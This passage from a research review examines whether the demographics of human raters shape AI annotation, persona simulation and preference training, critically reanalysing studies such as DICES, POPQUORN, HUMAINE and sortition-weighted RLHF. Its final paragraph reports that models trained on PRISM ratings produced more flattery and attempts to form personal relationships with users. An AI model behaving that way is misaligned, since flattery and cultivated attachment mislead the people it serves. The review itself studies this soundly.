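Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average scores with the comments' original scores from an earlier project. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters but only about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, which they took as a sign that the original raters were mostly White. Sample size is a simpler explanation. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 of the 262 raters were White. White raters therefore supplied six or seven ratings per comment, and all other raters together supplied about two. Agreement between individual raters was low (0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so an average of one or two ratings is much noisier than an average of six. By a standard reliability calculation, a group with the same views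 as the White raters but only one rating per comment would have a correlation of about 0.42 with the original scores.

### Weak and null results

Brown and colleagues had three language models label the texts from POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness tasks and from two toxicity datasets, then examined which human raters the models agreed with. How much a text's raters disagreed with one another was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with a rater. Gender, race and education mattered little, with estimated probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group. The models agreed slightly more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but slightly less on one of the toxicity tasks.

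This is good evidence that the models did not consistently agree more with one group, but weaker evidence about whether human groups differ from each other. When people split evenly between two labels, a model can agree with only half of them, so the amount of disagreement over a text necessarily predicts agreement with the model. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-White raters into one group. In POPQUORN, Black raters gave higher offensiveness scores than White raters and Hispanic raters gave lower ones, so combining these two groups hides part of the difference.

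*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct null result. In the study, 550 people judged 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people on each. Each dilemma offered two actions, such as confronting a colleague who spreads lies or letting it go, and only one action expressed a trait such as assertiveness or empathy. On average, men and women chose the action expressing the trait at rates within 2 percentage points of each other for all four traits. British and American raters were within 4 points of each other, and no two age groups were more than 6 points apart. The largest age gap was for empathy, where people under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 chose it 41%.

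Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the rates as consistent across groups, though they report no intervals or tests. The result suggests that the group variance in the multilevel model is small. The group × text variance could still be large, because groups with equal averages may make opposite choices on individual dilemmas, and ten raters per dilemma are too few to identify those dilemmas. Most of the raters were from the United States or Britain, so the study provides little evidence about wider cultural differences.

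The result still makes it unlikely that, in this population, one gender or age group gives much more assertive or impulsive advice overall. It also shows that the differences found for safety and offence do not necessarily extend to other subjective judgements.

### Ambiguous texts and texts about the rater's own group

Group differences are easiest to see on ambiguous texts, even if the groups differ equally in severity on every text. Suppose one group's threshold for calling a text unsafe is 0.3 lower than another's on the scale in the table of combined traits. On a borderline text, 56% of the first group and 44% of the second might call it unsafe. On a plainly harmless text, the same difference in severity might mean 2% of the first group and 1% of the second.

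DICES and POPQUORN both contain more difficult material than ordinary conversations. In DICES, people deliberately provoked the chatbot. For POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens chose more comments from the middle of the offensiveness range because they expected raters' backgrounds to matter most there. The group differences in these datasets are therefore probably larger than they would be in a random sample of chatbot conversations.

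Raters can judge a text about their own group differently from other raters, because they may understand a reference that others miss or take less seriously. In one DICES conversation, the user proposed to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Seventy percent of Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference, and point out that the label could depend on who is in the rater pool.

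That explanation is plausible, but the percentages come from only 23 Black and 25 White raters, and a 95% interval for the gap is about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers also chose this conversation as an illustration, and chance alone could produce several gaps as large among 350 conversations. The Rasch analysis doesn't show whether Black raters are more sensitive to racial content in general, because it grouped them with Latino and multiracial raters.

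Earlier research on social media also found that ratings varied with raters' demographics. According to Homan and colleagues, Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that raters' demographics were related to whether they flagged anti-Black posts as offensive. The relationship was weaker for posts that were merely vulgar or written in African American English. *DICES Dataset* also cites research in which Black and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from people outside those groups.

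Differences between rater groups also depend on content when people judge images. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, 630 raters balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity judged AI-generated images. These differences varied with the type of safety violation and did not match those found for text. *Whose View of Safety?*, which covers 1,000 prompts for image generators, also reports differences that depend on context.

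Belonging to a group does not guarantee that a rater will draw on relevant experience. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (*Activating the Annotator*, 2026) tested this with 30 invented posts about immigration, religion and gender. They wrote the posts to look harmless at first glance but to mean something different to people familiar with prejudice against the group concerned. According to their Prolific profiles, half of the 104 raters had relevant personal experience, such as having migrated, and half did not. Each rater scored ten posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful).

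Raters recruited for their experience found the posts more relevant to themselves than other raters did. The posts were designed to divide the two groups, but the groups' harm scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.61). However, a sample of this size would usually miss a real difference smaller than about 0.3 points.

Before the rating task, the researchers also had 60 of the participants talk with an AI interviewer about their own experience, and gave them a written summary to consult. Their harm scores averaged 3.12, compared with 2.78 for participants who had no interview (p = 0.029), and they disagreed more. On posts about gender, the average hardly changed but the scores varied more, because the interview seems to have moved people's scores in opposite directions. The increase in harm scores was larger among people who had not been recruited for relevant experience.

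Part of the overall increase could reflect which posts each group rated, since 60% of the interviewed participants rated the immigration posts but only 45% of the others did. This can't explain the whole increase, because 25 of the 30 posts received higher harm scores after interviews. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's summary may have influenced people's judgements, and that the effects would probably be smaller on ordinary posts. If the finding holds up, developers who want labels to reflect migrants' knowledge will need to do more than recruit migrants, because how the task is introduced also affects whether raters use what they know.

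## Experiments that predict ratings from demographics

The studies discussed so far compared group averages. A stricter test is whether knowing a person's age, gender or country helps predict how that person will rate a text. Researchers train two versions of a model to predict ratings, one from the text alone and one from the text and the rater's demographics. They then compare how accurately the two versions predict ratings not used in training.

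The held-back ratings should come from people who don't appear in the training data. Otherwise the model can learn one person's rating habits and use that person's demographic profile to identify them. If demographics improve predictions for new people, the model must have learned something that members of a group share.

### Why a real group difference may not improve predictions

In DICES, 39.1% of Asian raters' labels were "unsafe", compared with 28.7% of White raters' labels. Because most labels in both groups were "not unsafe", that is the best guess for any rater in either group if the guesser hasn't seen the conversation. Knowing the rater's ethnicity doesn't change the guess, so it doesn't improve accuracy.

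Log loss is a more sensitive measure that depends on the probability a model gave to the answer the person chose. If each group supplies half the labels, replacing the overall rate with each group's own rate lowers the log loss by only about 1%. With enough raters, the 10-point difference would reach any level of statistical significance, but the improvement in prediction would stay at about 1%.

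The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a group's average behaviour describes its individual members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of research in which White raters were more likely than others to label African American English as toxic. Many White raters may not do so, even though the group does on average more often than others. A group's average is still a legitimate first guess about a member, but a poor one if the members differ widely.

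### Learning groups or learning individuals

Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 toxicity ratings that 5,002 Americans gave to social media comments. Their model had a separate final layer for each rater, which learned that person's rating habits. They then added layers shared by everyone in the same demographic group, such as an age band. As a control, they randomly assigned raters to groups of the same sizes.

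The demographic layers made no significant difference for groups based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. On a 100-point accuracy score that gives both labels equal weight, predictions for women scored 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with gender layers and 62.41 with layers for random groups.

Demographics could not easily improve the predictions in this test, because the model also learned from about 17 of each person's own ratings. The result suggests that group membership adds little once a model has a sample of someone's ratings. It doesn't show whether demographics would help predict the ratings of someone whose ratings the model hasn't seen.

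The later *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also tested predictions for raters the model had not seen in training. It combined five datasets, including DICES and POPQUORN, in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers trained a Llama model on the text alone, then added the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both.

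Demographics improved the predictions on all five tasks when the test used new texts but familiar raters. Rater IDs improved them much more, and adding demographics to the IDs made no substantial difference. The gain from demographics was negligible when the test used new raters.

The researchers suspected that the model was using demographic profiles as a substitute for ID numbers. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman in her early sixties with a graduate degree, a model can learn her habits from that description. They compared raters with unique profiles to raters with common ones. Predictions improved most for raters with unique profiles and did not improve consistently for those with common profiles. The improvement on familiar raters therefore came mostly from learning the habits of individuals. Researchers who tested only on new texts would have attributed it to demographics.

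The lack of improvement on new raters is weaker evidence that groups rate alike. The safety data came from only 104 people, so the model had few examples of each group to learn from. The researchers also scored only the most likely label, which a real group difference may not change, as in the DICES example.

### How much traits explain

Another approach is to calculate how much of the variation in existing ratings a set of traits explains. Hu and Collier (2024) did this for ten datasets in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, using a regression that also let the average rating vary by text. Their "persona variables" were mostly demographics, but some datasets also included attitudes or behaviour, such as media habits.

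These variables explained at most 10.6% of the variance. Hu and Collier give 1.4% as the lower end of the range, but the variables explained only 0.5% in one of their datasets, in which volunteers judged everyday behaviour.

These percentages understate how much of the disagreement between raters their traits explain, because the total variance includes differences between texts, which raters' traits cannot explain. The last column below excludes those differences from the total.

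| Ratings | Explained by traits | Explained by texts | Traits' share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | 1.4% | 44% | 2.5% |
| Offensiveness of comments (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 29% | 4% |
| Social bias in posts | 3.1% | 73% | 11% |
| Irony in posts | 9.1% | 20% | 11% |
| Toxicity of comments, with attitudes and behaviour | 10.6% | 24% | 14% |

Even by this measure, traits leave most disagreement unexplained. However, the regression has no group × text term, so it doesn't capture disagreements between groups about particular texts.

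Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, which looked only at variation among ratings of the same text. No single demographic trait explained more than 1.7% of this variation in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE, a cross-cultural dataset of offensiveness ratings. Overall agreement was 63–71%, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

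Traits predict some answers very well. When Hu and Collier applied their method to Americans' 2012 presidential votes, demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72% of the variance. The low figures for text ratings therefore reflect how weakly most ratings vary with the traits that researchers record, rather than a general limit on what a person's background can predict.

### Predicting groups instead of individuals

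Demographics could still improve predictions of a group's average rating. Wang and colleagues explain why with a formula for the expected squared error when a model predicts the average rating of *n* people:

error = model's error + σ² / *n*

Here σ² is the variance from individual differences that no demographic trait explains. Suppose that σ² is 0.2 and that demographics reduce the model's own error from 0.020 to 0.015. For a single rater, the total error falls from 0.220 to 0.215, or by 2%. For the average of 80 raters, it falls from 0.0225 to 0.0175, or by 22%. The model improves by the same amount in both cases, but the percentage is smaller for a single rater because σ² makes up most of the total.

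The researchers tested this on DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN, using some models that they only prompted and others that they trained. One version received only the text, another also received the rater's demographics, and a third had to reason about how those demographics might affect the rating. Each version predicted whether a given rater would call a text offensive, and the researchers averaged these predictions to estimate the share of all raters who would.

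| Measure | Text only | With demographics | With demographics and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for individuals, prompted models | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy for individuals, trained models | 58.3% | 58.0% | 56.5% |
| Squared error for all raters, prompted models | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Squared error for all raters, trained models | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

As expected, demographics helped little in predicting individual ratings and much more in predicting averages. But the improvement for averages may have a simpler cause. A model given only the text can't distinguish between raters, so it will tend to predict the same answer for all of them. If 40% of people find a comment offensive, predicting "no" for everyone gives an average with a squared error of 0.16. A model that varies its predictions from rater to rater can come closer to 40%, even if it is wrong about which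 raters are offended.

Two details support this explanation. First, demographics reduced the prompted models' error about twice as much for the whole pool as for single groups. Averaging more raters should make a gain easier to see but not larger, because the formula adds the same amount of noise to every version's error. Second, when the researchers converted the averages back into a yes or no, the prompted models' accuracy for the whole pool rose only from 67.3% to 68.0% with demographics and 69.0% with reasoning. Assigning demographic profiles to raters at random, like the shuffled groups in the 2023 study, would distinguish between the two explanations.

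The formula itself is sound, but the evidence that today's models can use demographics to predict such averages is less convincing.

### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Some researchers skip the training and tell a language model to rate a text as, say, a Black woman would. This is cheaper than recruiting Black women, but it works only if the model can predict how they would answer.

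When Hu and Collier added raters' traits to the prompts of six large models, the predictions improved slightly on some measures and got worse on others. In a separate test on election survey questions, one of the best models captured 81% of the variance that a simple regression could explain. But when traits explained less than 10% of the variance in answers to a question, the models often captured none of it. Traits explain less than 10% of the variance in most rating tasks.

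Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked which groups such prompts help. They had 23 models predict the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness ratings from the five-dataset collection. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the five points of the rating scale with each group's ratings. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a drop of 0.25 is equivalent to moving all the probability one point along the scale.

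Without a demographic prompt, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) also reports that language models' judgements of harmful content consistently differ from those of some demographic groups.

Adding a demographic profile had almost no average effect on instruction-tuned models. But it brought them closer to White raters, men, and people with a high school or college education, and moved them away from Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where the match fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women. A loss of 0.087 is equivalent to moving about a third of the probability by one point. Models without instruction tuning improved for every group, which suggests that instruction tuning causes these losses.

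The figures below show why the offensiveness scores fell. They compare how much each group's actual ratings differed from the average with how much its profile shifted the instruction-tuned models' predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Profile | Real difference | Shift in the models |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
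| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black raters and produced a difference for women that the human ratings did not show. On politeness, the Asian profile raised the models' ratings, although Asian raters gave lower ones. Many models still came closer to the human ratings on that task, because they had been rating politeness too low and most profiles raised their ratings. A better match after a demographic prompt therefore does not prove that the model has learned how that group rates.

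The real differences are uncertain because each comment had few Black or Asian raters. The invented difference for women is the most reliable part of the result, because men and women each gave about half the ratings.

More detailed prompts don't reliably solve the problem. Profiles that combined gender and race made the loss on offensiveness worse for Black women, and *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) finds that adding attributes can reduce agreement with human raters. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each of their 530 participants from that person's profile in the original PRISM study. The simulated participants roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the models. However, they predicted individual choices much less accurately than the participants' own consistency would allow, and they resembled each other much more than the real participants did.

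These failures are evidence of what language models have learned about human groups, but they don't measure how much those groups differ, because a model can reproduce a false stereotype of a group whose ratings really are distinctive.

### Predicting from a person's own ratings

If demographics are a poor predictor of a person's ratings, the person's past ratings may be a better one. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of information about a person: demographics, examples of past ratings, and a "value profile". To make a profile, a language model read some of the person's ratings and described the values behind them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model used one of the three kinds of information to predict the person's other ratings.

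The researchers trained this second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, measuring how much each kind of information reduced the log loss. Past ratings reduced it most. Value profiles preserved over 70% of that reduction in the four largest datasets, while demographics generally gave a small and insignificant improvement. In OpinionQA, a set of answers to American opinion surveys, political affiliation was highly predictive, and demographics reduced the loss more than value profiles did.

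They also sorted raters into clusters with similar profiles. In DICES, two clusters preserved 60% of the benefit of past ratings. Raters in one cluster were tolerant and those in the other were quick to see harm, so raters differed mainly in severity. With four clusters, every demographic group was spread almost evenly among them. In OpinionQA, the clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives, even though the model that wrote the profiles wasn't given any information about their politics.

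The comparison favours past ratings and value profiles, because both contain the person's own answers to the same kind of question. For example, a harsh rater's first ten labels will show that the rater is harsh. However, researchers cannot recruit people by value profile until those people have rated something, or at least answered questions about their values.

Demographics may also have been more useful in OpinionQA because it had more data, with about 10,000 respondents. The part of DICES that Sorensen and colleagues used had 160 raters, and the model learned about demographic groups from only 80 of them. But the subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Politics obviously predicts opinions on policy, and demographics improved predictions only minimally in a hate speech dataset with 864 raters.

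### The 66% limit in HUMAINE

Those datasets consist mostly of labels and opinions. For choices between chatbots, the largest test is in Prolific's June 2026 report on HUMAINE. The company measured features of each conversation, including length, hedging, flattery and quality as judged by a language model, and trained models to predict which response the person chose. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was the same for raters who were not in the training data.

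Prolific tried several ways to improve on this. Using a language model that read both responses and the rater's own past reasoning changed accuracy by about one point. Dividing raters into hidden preference classes did not improve it. In a third attempt, a language model explained choices it had already seen, and the team turned those explanations into new features. When the team scored these features again without revealing the choices, the features made predictions 1.4 points worse.

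The predictors did well when one response was clearly better and badly when the two were close. Prolific doesn't claim that the remaining errors are noise, since people may have stable preferences that its features don't capture. The company also links the 66% accuracy to the 65% of variance that one factor explains in its questionnaire, but accuracy and explained variance are different quantities, so the similar numbers are little evidence of a connection.

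A planned test-retest study, in which the same people judge the same comparisons twice, could distinguish noise from stable preferences. Suppose the best possible accuracy in predicting choices were 66%, and people chose independently each time with the same probabilities. If people had a 66% chance of picking the likelier response in every comparison, they would repeat their choice 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). If 32% of choices were certain and the rest were coin flips, they would repeat their choice 66% of the time.

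If people repeat their choices much more than 66% of the time, they have stable preferences that the predictors missed. A rate close to 55% would mean that no predictor could do much better than these did, and a rate in between would be inconclusive. Some people may repeat a choice because they remember it, so the study would need a long enough gap between the two sessions.

### Whether judging style matters more than demographics

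Prolific couldn't predict the winner from who the rater was, but it did find that people judge differently. The three families of judging style described earlier were near-complete agreement (42% of votes), partial ties (41%) and contradictions (17%). Prolific also found about 15 finer patterns within these families.

Raters tend to repeat their patterns. The 9,681 people with at least two comparisons were on average 2.7 times as likely to repeat a pattern as they would be if patterns were unrelated to people. This figure must refer to the finer patterns, since 2.7 times 42% is more than 100%. If a typical pattern makes up 7% of votes, someone who has shown it once shows it again about 19% of the time and judges differently the rest of the time.

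Prolific also reports that, in the model pairs with the most comparisons, a model's share of wins differs by 25 to 40 percentage points between judging styles, far more than between any demographic groups. It concludes that preferences depend on judging style and barely on demographics.

The comparison is unfair because Prolific infers the style from a set of answers that includes the vote. Suppose all raters are identical, and model A writes better while model B is more accurate. In half the conversations, only the difference in writing is noticeable, and A wins 70% of those. In the other half, only the difference in accuracy is noticeable, and A wins 35%. Sorting the votes by which quality decided them produces a 35-point gap between two "styles", but the gap comes entirely from differences between the conversations, since every rater judges the same way.

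Small samples may widen the gaps further. HUMAINE's 51 models form 1,275 pairs, averaging about 40 decisive votes each. Even if a pair had 200 votes, split equally among the three families, the difference between two families would have a standard error of about 9 points.

Prolific acknowledges that a style describes a judgement but doesn't predict it, and that nobody can recruit raters by style. A fair test would assign each rater a style from earlier votes and then compare the styles' win shares on later votes. The company tried and failed to predict winners from raters' histories, which suggests that the gaps between styles would be much smaller than 25 to 40 points.

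Those histories did help to predict whether a rater would call a tie. Given one tie and one vote with a winner, a predictor correctly identified the tie 56% of the time without the rater's history and 65–70% of the time with it. Part of what Prolific calls style may therefore be a habit of using or avoiding the "tie" button. This habit could affect tie rates without changing which model the person prefers.

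In a second planned study, Prolific is contacting HUMAINE participants again to measure their psychology, decision-making, taste and attitudes to AI. These measurements don't depend on the votes, so they could show whether anything about a person predicts how they will judge. The company expects to predict how readily people choose a winner and which qualities they give weight to, but not which model they choose. It will consider the study a success if the new measurements predict these outcomes better than demographics do. The association for demographics is only about 0.1, or 1% of the variance, so a trait could pass this test and still explain very little. Prolific does not appear to have published either study as of early December 2026.

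## Experiments that train models on balanced ratings

Researchers can directly test whether balance matters for training by training one model on ratings from a balanced or reweighted rater pool and another on ratings from the original pool, then comparing the models' answers. Few researchers have tried this, partly because few public datasets record who the raters were. Judging which answers are better also requires a standard, which has to come from some group of people or from another AI model.

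### Choosing raters by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) chose raters by sortition, the lottery that citizens' assemblies use to recruit ordinary people to deliberate on public questions. The lottery draws only panels that meet demographic quotas. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, draws panels from the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable comparisons. The quotas follow the US adult population on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and each category may miss its target by up to a tenth. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 people.

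Many different panels of 145 raters meet the quotas, and the algorithm picks one by lottery. It sets the lottery's odds to make the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Raters with the same seven traits have the same chance.

Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the "soft panel", they kept every rater and weighted each one by the chance of being drawn. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is low when the model favours the answers that raters preferred. If *L*ᵢ is the average loss over rater *i*'s comparisons, πᵢ is that rater's chance of selection and *k* is the panel size, the two objectives are:

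hard loss = (1 / *k*) × Σ *L*ᵢ, summed over the panel

soft loss = Σ πᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σ πᵢ, summed over all raters

Using each rater's average gives everyone on the panel an equal say, however many comparisons they made.

The soft loss equals the hard loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. Rater *i* is on the panel with probability πᵢ and, if selected, adds *L*ᵢ / *k* to the hard loss, so the rater's expected contribution is πᵢ*L*ᵢ / *k*. Summing over all raters gives (1 / *k*) × Σ πᵢ*L*ᵢ. Every panel has exactly *k* members, so the selection probabilities sum to *k*, and replacing *k* with Σ πᵢ gives the soft loss.

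Suppose a pool has eight younger raters and two older ones, and a panel of four must have two of each. Both older raters are certain to be drawn, and each younger rater has a one in four chance. The chances add up to two for each age group, so each group has half of the total weight. The soft panel is therefore a kind of post-stratification on seven traits at once. It matches each trait separately, so it can have the right shares of women and graduates but the wrong share of female graduates.

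### How the trained models compared

The researchers used direct preference optimization to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, starting from versions that Meta had not yet tuned for conversation. For comparison, they also trained models on unweighted ratings from all PRISM raters, and on ratings from PRISM's own representative US sample.

Their standard was a 75-clause "constitution" for AI models from an earlier project, in which about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, proposed rules and voted on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in a new random order each time. The last three columns below give the average number of the other four models that each model beat.

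| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All PRISM raters | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The models rank in the same order at every size. Among the largest models, the hard-panel model beat the all-raters model 61.8% of the time and the US-sample model 57.6% of the time. The soft-panel model beat the all-raters model only 52.0% of the time, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. Its lead in the table's units grew from 0.04 in the smallest model to 0.08 in the largest. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative ratings move a model towards the values of a representative public.

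### Whether balance explains the ranking

The soft panel's result is evidence against that conclusion. Both panels aim at the same demographic mix, so if the mix explained the gains, both should have improved the model by a similar amount. But in the largest model, the soft panel's lead over the full pool is about a seventh of the hard panel's. Most of the hard panel's advantage must come from something else, such as which 145 people the lottery picked or how the smaller dataset affected training.

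Repetition is one possible explanation for the ranking. Every model was trained for 3,538 steps, which is two passes over the full dataset but about 12 over the US sample's comparisons and 20 over the hard panel's. The models' ranking therefore matches the number of times they were trained on each comparison. Because the models with less data had changed more during training, Sana and colleagues retrained the largest models for fewer steps, so that all the models changed by about the same amount. The ranking stayed the same, but the shorter runs still made about 7 passes over the US sample and 12 over the hard panel. None of these models had any conversational training beforehand, so the extra repetition may simply have taught them to answer questions better.

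The demographic explanation also fits the raters' countries poorly. Only 56 of the hard panel's 145 members came from PRISM's American study, and most of the others were from Britain and other countries. If the ranking measured closeness to American values, the all-American sample should have done better than the mostly foreign panel. Sana and colleagues suggest that the lottery may cover rare combinations of traits better than the US sample does, but they did not test this.

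They also drew only one panel, with no randomly drawn panel to compare it with. In the original PRISM analysis, random draws of 100 raters were too noisy to separate the top ten models, and this panel of 145 is not much larger. The reported intervals reflect variation between questions and between the judge's rankings, not between panels. A better test would draw several panels with quotas and several of the same size at random, then train a model on each for the same number of steps.

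The comparison between the soft panel and the full pool is cleaner, because both use the same raters and the same comparisons. But the soft panel's weights correct the demographic mix and also stop people who made many comparisons from counting for more than others. The unweighted model has neither correction, so the 52.0% win rate can't be attributed to demographics alone. The judge also favored longer answers by a wider margin, choosing them in 53.7% of all the comparisons, so a modest difference in length could account for part of the gap.

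If all the results hold, they show which model GPT-5.2 rated closest to an American constitution. A developer with users in India or Brazil would need a different standard, and the models' ranking might change. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic representation is only part of democratic legitimacy, and the title of a later version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, no longer contains the word "democratic".

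Whether representation should matter depends on why the developer asks for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the developer's judgement, provide evidence, or have authority over how the model behaves. If raters extend the developer's judgement, complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced, because the raters are only applying the developer's standard. OpenAI's early practice of choosing labellers who agreed with its researchers makes sense on that view. If raters have authority, leaving a group out is directly unfair to it, even if including it would not have changed the finished model.

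### Training on one group's ratings

Researchers can also test whether the raters matter by training separate models on different groups' ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025, published at the AAAI conference in 2026). They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany (seven did not give a country). Each person scored five answers on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

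The prompts all concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to expose bias or provoke harmful output. A model without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes after being told to answer as, for example, someone who believes in patriarchy. The researchers aimed for a balanced sample, but 44% of participants were 30 or younger, 4% were over 60, and there were almost three times as many liberals as conservatives.

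The paper's headline figures, such as men rating answers "18% less toxic" than women, are differences in odds. The last column below converts them to the chance that someone in the first group gives a rating above a certain level, if someone in the comparison group has a 50% chance of doing so.

| Groups compared | Quality | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
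| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black and White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black and White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

These seven differences are the only significant ones among the 70 that Ali and colleagues tested. Chance alone would produce three or four at the 5% level, but all seven have p-values of 0.01 or less, so most are probably real. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

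The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from paired groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses, from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no clear effect on emotional awareness.

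Ali and colleagues call the higher scores improvements, but that depends on accepting GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants had, so the two groups may apply the term differently. If GPT-4o-mini's ratings are closer to those of White raters, a model trained on White raters' judgements will score higher even if Black users would prefer the one trained on Black raters' judgements. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but they did not ask members of each group to rate the trained models.

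All seven models also learned from the same ratings, so their agreement does not show that the group effects would hold with other raters. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and if those participants were unusual, all seven models would reflect that. Training on two random halves of a single group would show how much models differ by chance, but the paper does not report such a test.

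### Group effects and design effects

In the same study, the researchers varied how they collected and combined the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, while taking the majority rating for each answer reduced it by 0.158. The paper's claim that preserving disagreement works 53% better comes from these two figures. A two-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.198, so the five-point scale did 22% better. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 18% difference in odds between men and women, but the toxicity scores can be.

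| Choice compared | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | 0.203 |
| Direct preference optimization or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.139 |
| All ratings or the majority rating | 0.084 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 |
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 |
| All ratings or the average rating | 0.013 |

On toxicity, the method of combining ratings could matter more than twice as much as the raters' gender, while the choice of scale mattered only slightly more than gender. Training on emotional awareness raised the score by only 0.083, so the gaps of 0.049 and 0.046 between groups are more than half the size of that gain. They are also close to the 0.055 gap between the two training methods, so the raters' background is not always a minor factor compared with technical choices.

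"Preserving disagreement" probably did better than using the majority rating because the majority rating was often just one person's rating. About three people rated each answer on a five-option scale, and most answers received mixed ratings. When three people chose three different options, the researchers broke the tie at random. This would explain why the majority rating did little better than keeping a single rater's judgement (a reduction of 0.146). Averaging also leaves one rating per answer and hides who disagreed, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. The improvement came from using the information in all the ratings, which doesn't require a record of the disagreement.

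The other design effects partly reflect differences in the amount of data. Keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the answers. The two-point ratings were converted from the five-point ratings by dropping the "neutral" answers. Ratings collected on a two-point scale would have no "neutral" answers to drop, so they might train a model better than the converted ones did.

### Related tests and the lack of a replication

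As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated either experiment. The closest study with human judges is PRISM-X, which compared pooled with personalised training but did not balance the pool. Participants rated the model trained on pooled PRISM ratings 4.3 points out of 100 higher than the original Llama, but much of this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. Responses from the two models trained on PRISM ratings also contained more flattery and more attempts to form a personal relationship with the user. If training on PRISM ratings produces these behaviours regardless of who gave the ratings, comparisons between models trained on different parts of PRISM may partly measure how strongly each model picked up the behaviours.

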